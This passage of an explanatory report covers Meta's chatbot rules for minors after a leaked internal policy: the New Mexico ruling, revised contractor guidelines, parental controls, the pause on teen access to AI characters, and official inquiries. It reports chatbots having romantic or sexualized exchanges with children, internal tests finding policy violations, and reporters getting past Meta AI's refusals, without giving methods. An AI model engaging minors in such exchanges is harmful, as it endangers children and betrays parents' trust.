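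It is unclear how much chatbots mattered to the verdict. The court's summary of the jury phase does not mention them. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reported that Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited internal Meta tests in which its chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time. McCoy testified during the jury phase, but neither NYU Tandon nor the court says whether the jurors heard that figure. The figure is also better evidence of poor enforcement than of what the rules allowed, because the tests measured how often the chatbots broke Meta's policies.

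The second phase, which Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury in May, did cover chatbots. On 6 August 2026, he ruled that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for measures such as mental health treatment, in addition to the jury's penalty. He based the finding mainly on how Instagram and Facebook recommended accounts and held teenagers' attention. On chatbots, he cited testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could use them for sexualized interactions and why this was dangerous for minors.

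Meta had expressed what the judge called "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended. He was unpersuaded because the company had also presented extensive evidence that teenagers worked around its other safety tools. He concluded that adolescents and others were "reasonably expected" to use the chatbots in harmful ways.

The judge ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with its chatbots. Meta must also prevent adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The order covers romance as well as sex, rejecting the distinction the Standards had relied on. It applies for five years on Facebook and Instagram but not on WhatsApp, which the judge found had not contributed to the nuisance.

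Calvert (2026) criticized the ruling in *Lessons from New Mexico*, an article for the think tank American Enterprise Institute. Calvert argued that states should not use public nuisance laws to make judges redesign services built around speech.

The court did not rule on Meta's claim of error. The jury considered what Meta had told the public about its platforms, and the judge considered the harm the platforms caused and how to reduce it. Neither had to decide who approved the Standards or what those people intended, and the judgment does not mention the Standards.

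## What did Meta and governments change after the report?

Meta deleted the provisions on children in August 2025, and by September its contractors were using guidelines that banned romantic role play with minors. In January 2026 Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to AI characters, and it has not announced the characters' return. Two US senators asked Meta for the Standards, but the document is still not public.

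### The deletion and the passages Meta kept

After Meta deleted the passage, raters could no longer cite the Standards as a reason to accept a romantic reply to a child, but the edit did not by itself change any model.

Meta left the other passages that Reuters had asked about as they were, and no public source shows whether it has revised them since.

Meta seems to have become more permissive, at least with adults. In October 2026, a WIRED reporter got sexually explicit text from Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta restricts to people aged 18 and over. According to *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林承志, 2026), a Meta spokesman defended this, telling WIRED that adults could choose to have such conversations.

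### Interim measures for teenagers

About two weeks after the report, Meta announced changes to chatbot training and access. It said it would update its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid sexual role play with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* reported that the new training also covered self-harm and romantic content.

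Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway said teenagers would now be able to use only AI characters that promoted education and creativity. Users had made sexualized characters with names such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*.

Training makes a bad reply less likely but can't rule it out, and Wall Street Journal reporters had already got around Meta AI's refusals. Blocking a character prevents it from sending any bad reply, but only if Meta knows which users are teenagers.

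### The September 2025 guidelines for contractors

In September, Business Insider obtained the guidelines that Meta's contractors were then using to train its chatbots, and published an excerpt. Like the Standards, these guidelines were written rules used directly in training. The table compares the two documents, using the summaries in Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* and Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation*.

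| Chatbot behaviour | The Standards, before the deletion | September 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic role play with a minor | Acceptable if it described no sexual actions | Unacceptable |
| Playing a minor in romantic role play | No rule reported | Unacceptable |
| Remarks on a child's attractiveness | Acceptable | No separate rule reported |
| Sexualizing a child under 13 | Unacceptable to describe the child as sexually desirable | Unacceptable "in any way" |
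| Advising a minor on romantic or intimate physical contact | No rule reported | Unacceptable |
| Discussing child abuse | No rule reported | Acceptable unless the reply "enables, encourages, or endorses" abuse |

The ban on romantic role play applied if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. It therefore covered adults who wanted a chatbot to act as a teenager, a use that Meta's head of child safety policy had called indefensible in January 2024. It also avoided the ambiguous phrase "between adults and minors" in Meta's August statement.

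Raters no longer had to decide whether a romantic scene was explicit enough to count as sexual. The Standards' sample conversation with a high school student, which stopped at kissing, would clearly have violated the new guidelines. Fox News paraphrased Stone as telling Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy of prohibiting "sexualized or romantic roleplay involving minors". His statement to Reuters a month earlier had mentioned only sexualized role play.

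The sample with the eight-year-old is less straightforward, because the child asked for an opinion and did not start a role play. The rule against sexualizing children under 13 "in any way" should cover it. But the Standards also had a rule to protect children under 13 and still allowed the sample, so much still depended on how raters understood "sexualize". Neither summary reports a rule on complimenting a 15-year-old's body outside role play, though the full guidelines may have contained one.

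The ban on advice was stricter than any rule Reuters quoted from the Standards. Chatbots could still give minors non-sexual advice about "social challenges", so one could presumably help a 14-year-old make up with a friend but not prepare for a first kiss. However, a teenager who asks how to turn down unwanted touching is also asking about intimate contact, so a cautious rater might reject a useful answer.

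The guidelines distinguished discussing abuse from helping someone commit it. A chatbot could explain in general terms how abusers groom children by gaining their trust, and could discuss exploitation for academic or preventive purposes. It could not endorse sexual relationships between adults and children or explain how to find abuse material. "Enables" is probably the hardest of the rule's three words to apply. A rater can see from the text whether a reply encourages or endorses abuse, but whether it enables abuse depends partly on who is asking and how detailed the answer is.

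Fiction is another difficult case. A teenager might ask the chatbot to write a love story about two invented characters, rather than to play a character itself, as in role play. Neither Engadget nor Fox News describes how the guidelines treated such a request.

### Parental controls

In October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). The controls would let parents turn off their teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics the teenager discussed. The first control resembled the off switch that Meta's staff had pushed for without success by March 2024.

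Meta also adopted a new standard that its chatbots' replies to teenagers should not "feel out of place" in a film suitable for viewers aged 13 and over. The standard is easy for parents to understand but imprecise about romance, since many such films are love stories. To address romance, Meta relied on limiting teenagers to characters that dealt with subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Meta later added a note that the Motion Picture Association, the US film industry body whose public guidelines had inspired the standard, had not endorsed it.

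The controls over characters were due in early 2026, but Meta first removed teenagers' access to the characters. Meta began showing parents conversation topics in April 2026, but only for Meta AI. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), parents who supervised a teenager's account could see the past week's topics, such as "Health and Wellbeing", and narrower categories within them. A topic appeared even if Meta AI had declined to answer. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reported that Meta extended the feature to the separate Meta AI app in October 2026.

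This feature did not change the chatbots' rules, their training or teenagers' access to them. It could prompt a conversation at home, but parents did not see the messages, so they could not tell whether a chatbot had replied appropriately.

### Teenagers lose access to AI characters

On 23 January 2026 Meta announced that it would stop teenagers around the world from using AI characters "in the coming weeks". The block applied to anyone who had registered a teenager's birthday, and to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age prediction technology identified as probable teenagers. Both groups could still use Meta AI.

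Meta's pause on teen access to AI characters was the biggest change to access after the report. It went well beyond the deleted provisions because it removed harmless characters along with romantic ones. Meta said the pause was temporary while it built a new version of the characters, to which the promised parental controls would apply. Meta announced the pause a week before it was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). The trial may have influenced the timing, but the only reason Meta gave was its work on the new version.

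Teenagers do not appear to have regained access to any characters. Meta updated its announcement in April 2026 to add the note about film ratings but left the pause in place.

### The measures of July 2026

With the characters gone, Meta AI's own behavior mattered most for teenagers. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), published in July, says that by default the assistant "is trained not to engage in sexual or romantic conversations with teens". This is broader than the September ban as Engadget and Fox News summarized it, because it covers all romantic conversation, not only role play. It is also much stricter than the spring 2025 version of Meta AI for teenagers, which refused only to go beyond kissing. But the announcement includes no test results showing how often the model follows this training.

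Most of the July announcement concerned suicide and self-harm. Meta began alerting supervising parents if a teenager's chat suggested a risk. A dedicated AI system flags the conversations, and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. Meta also asked more than 75 clinicians to assess replies to hundreds of prompts, and said it was using their feedback to improve the assistant's answers.

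Parents could also switch their teenager from the default setting to a stricter one, "Limited Content", in which Meta AI declines a wider range of prompts. Meta did not say whether the setting works through training, instructions to the model or a filter.

### The end of character creation in AI Studio

Meta announced the end of character creation and editing on 10 August 2026, in a notice added to its original AI Studio announcement. It said it was focusing on products that use a newer model, Muse Spark, and that existing characters would stay active but move to its "latest model infrastructure".

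The notice did not mention the AI Studio policies, which set out what characters users could make. The policies mattered much less now that nobody could make new ones. Meta could still use them as grounds for removing an existing character that was overly sexual or presented itself as under 18. But makers could no longer fix a character that broke the rules, so Meta would presumably have to remove it or leave it running.

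Moving the old characters to a new model may affect conversations more than the end of editing does. A character's name and personality stay the same, but a different model writes its replies, and that model's training determines how far a flirtatious persona will go. The rules that matter are therefore the ones Meta gives its raters, which it does not publish.

The notice also did not mention teenagers. In January, Meta had promised them a new version of AI characters, and it is unclear whether the products based on Muse Spark are that version or have replaced the plan for it.

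### What officials demanded and what they got

The day after the report, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, opened an investigation. Hawley (2025) asked Meta for "every draft, redline, and final version" of the Standards, including regional variants and the policies that came before and after it. He also asked for a list of the products it governed, internal reports on risks such as romantic role play and in-person meetings, and records of who decided to change the rules, when and why.

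These records could settle much of the dispute over whether the guidance was an error. Successive drafts would show when Meta added the passages on children and whether anyone had questioned them. Hawley set a deadline of 19 September 2025. Fox News reported that Meta missed it, citing a technical issue, but then began to provide documents. It did not report whether those documents included the Standards.

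Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta on 8 September, urging it, as he had in 2023, to stop minors from using its chatbots. He requested a copy of the Standards and asked how staff added examples to the document and who approved them. He also asked whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation if a user said they were under 13. Markey gave Meta until 29 September to answer, but no reply is public. Meta later stopped teenagers from using its AI characters, which was part of what he wanted, but still let them use Meta AI.

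The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened its own inquiry in September 2025. The inquiry examined whether chatbots from Meta and five other companies could harm children and teenagers, according to ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry*. Meta announced its parental controls the following month. The inquiry may have encouraged this, but Meta was also facing pressure from Congress, the press and the courts.

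When Brazil demanded in August that Meta remove childlike sexual chatbots, Meta pointed to its existing policies. It is unclear whether the Brazilian case, the federal inquiry or Hawley's investigation has formally ended.

In the United States, 44 state attorneys general also sent a letter after the report. A year later, on 26 August 2026, Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, worth about $18 billion over ten years. According to Meta (2026), the agreement is subject to court approval and includes daily time limits, a block on overnight use and annual checks by an independent auditor. The company's summary does not mention chatbots. The agreement commits Meta to keeping teenagers in the 13+ content setting by default. That setting also governs conversations with Meta AI, but it is unclear from the summary whether the commitment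 covers those conversations.

New Mexico did not join the agreement, but the judgment it won that month does cover chatbots. Meta can't change that judgment on its own the way it can rewrite its contractor guidelines.

### Whether Meta should publish its rules

The public has learned about Meta's detailed rules only through leaks to Reuters and Business Insider, and Meta declined to give Reuters the revised Standards.

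Willison valued the Standards as a guide to how such systems behave, and he called for more openness from AI companies about "these kinds of decisions". The Reuters report supports his call, because the published bans sounded strict and only the worked examples showed that raters were supposed to accept a romantic reply to a child. If Meta had published those examples, parents and researchers could have objected before the company trained its models with them.

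Willison did not explain why he found the secrecy understandable, and Reuters reported no reason from Meta. Detailed examples could help people word requests to stay just inside a limit, and publishing them could embarrass Meta, since any honest set of rules for raters has to include offensive replies. The first concern is reasonable for instructions on detecting abusers, but much weaker for a rule such as the ban on romantic role play with minors, which gives an abuser little to exploit. Meta could publish rules of that kind with a few examples and keep the more sensitive material private.

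Meta's announcements since the report describe the 13+ standard and the training against romantic conversations with teenagers, so outsiders can test its chatbots against these stated intentions. But the announcements include none of the paired examples that showed raters where the limits were, and Meta has not publicly answered Markey's request for updated examples of acceptable replies to minors.
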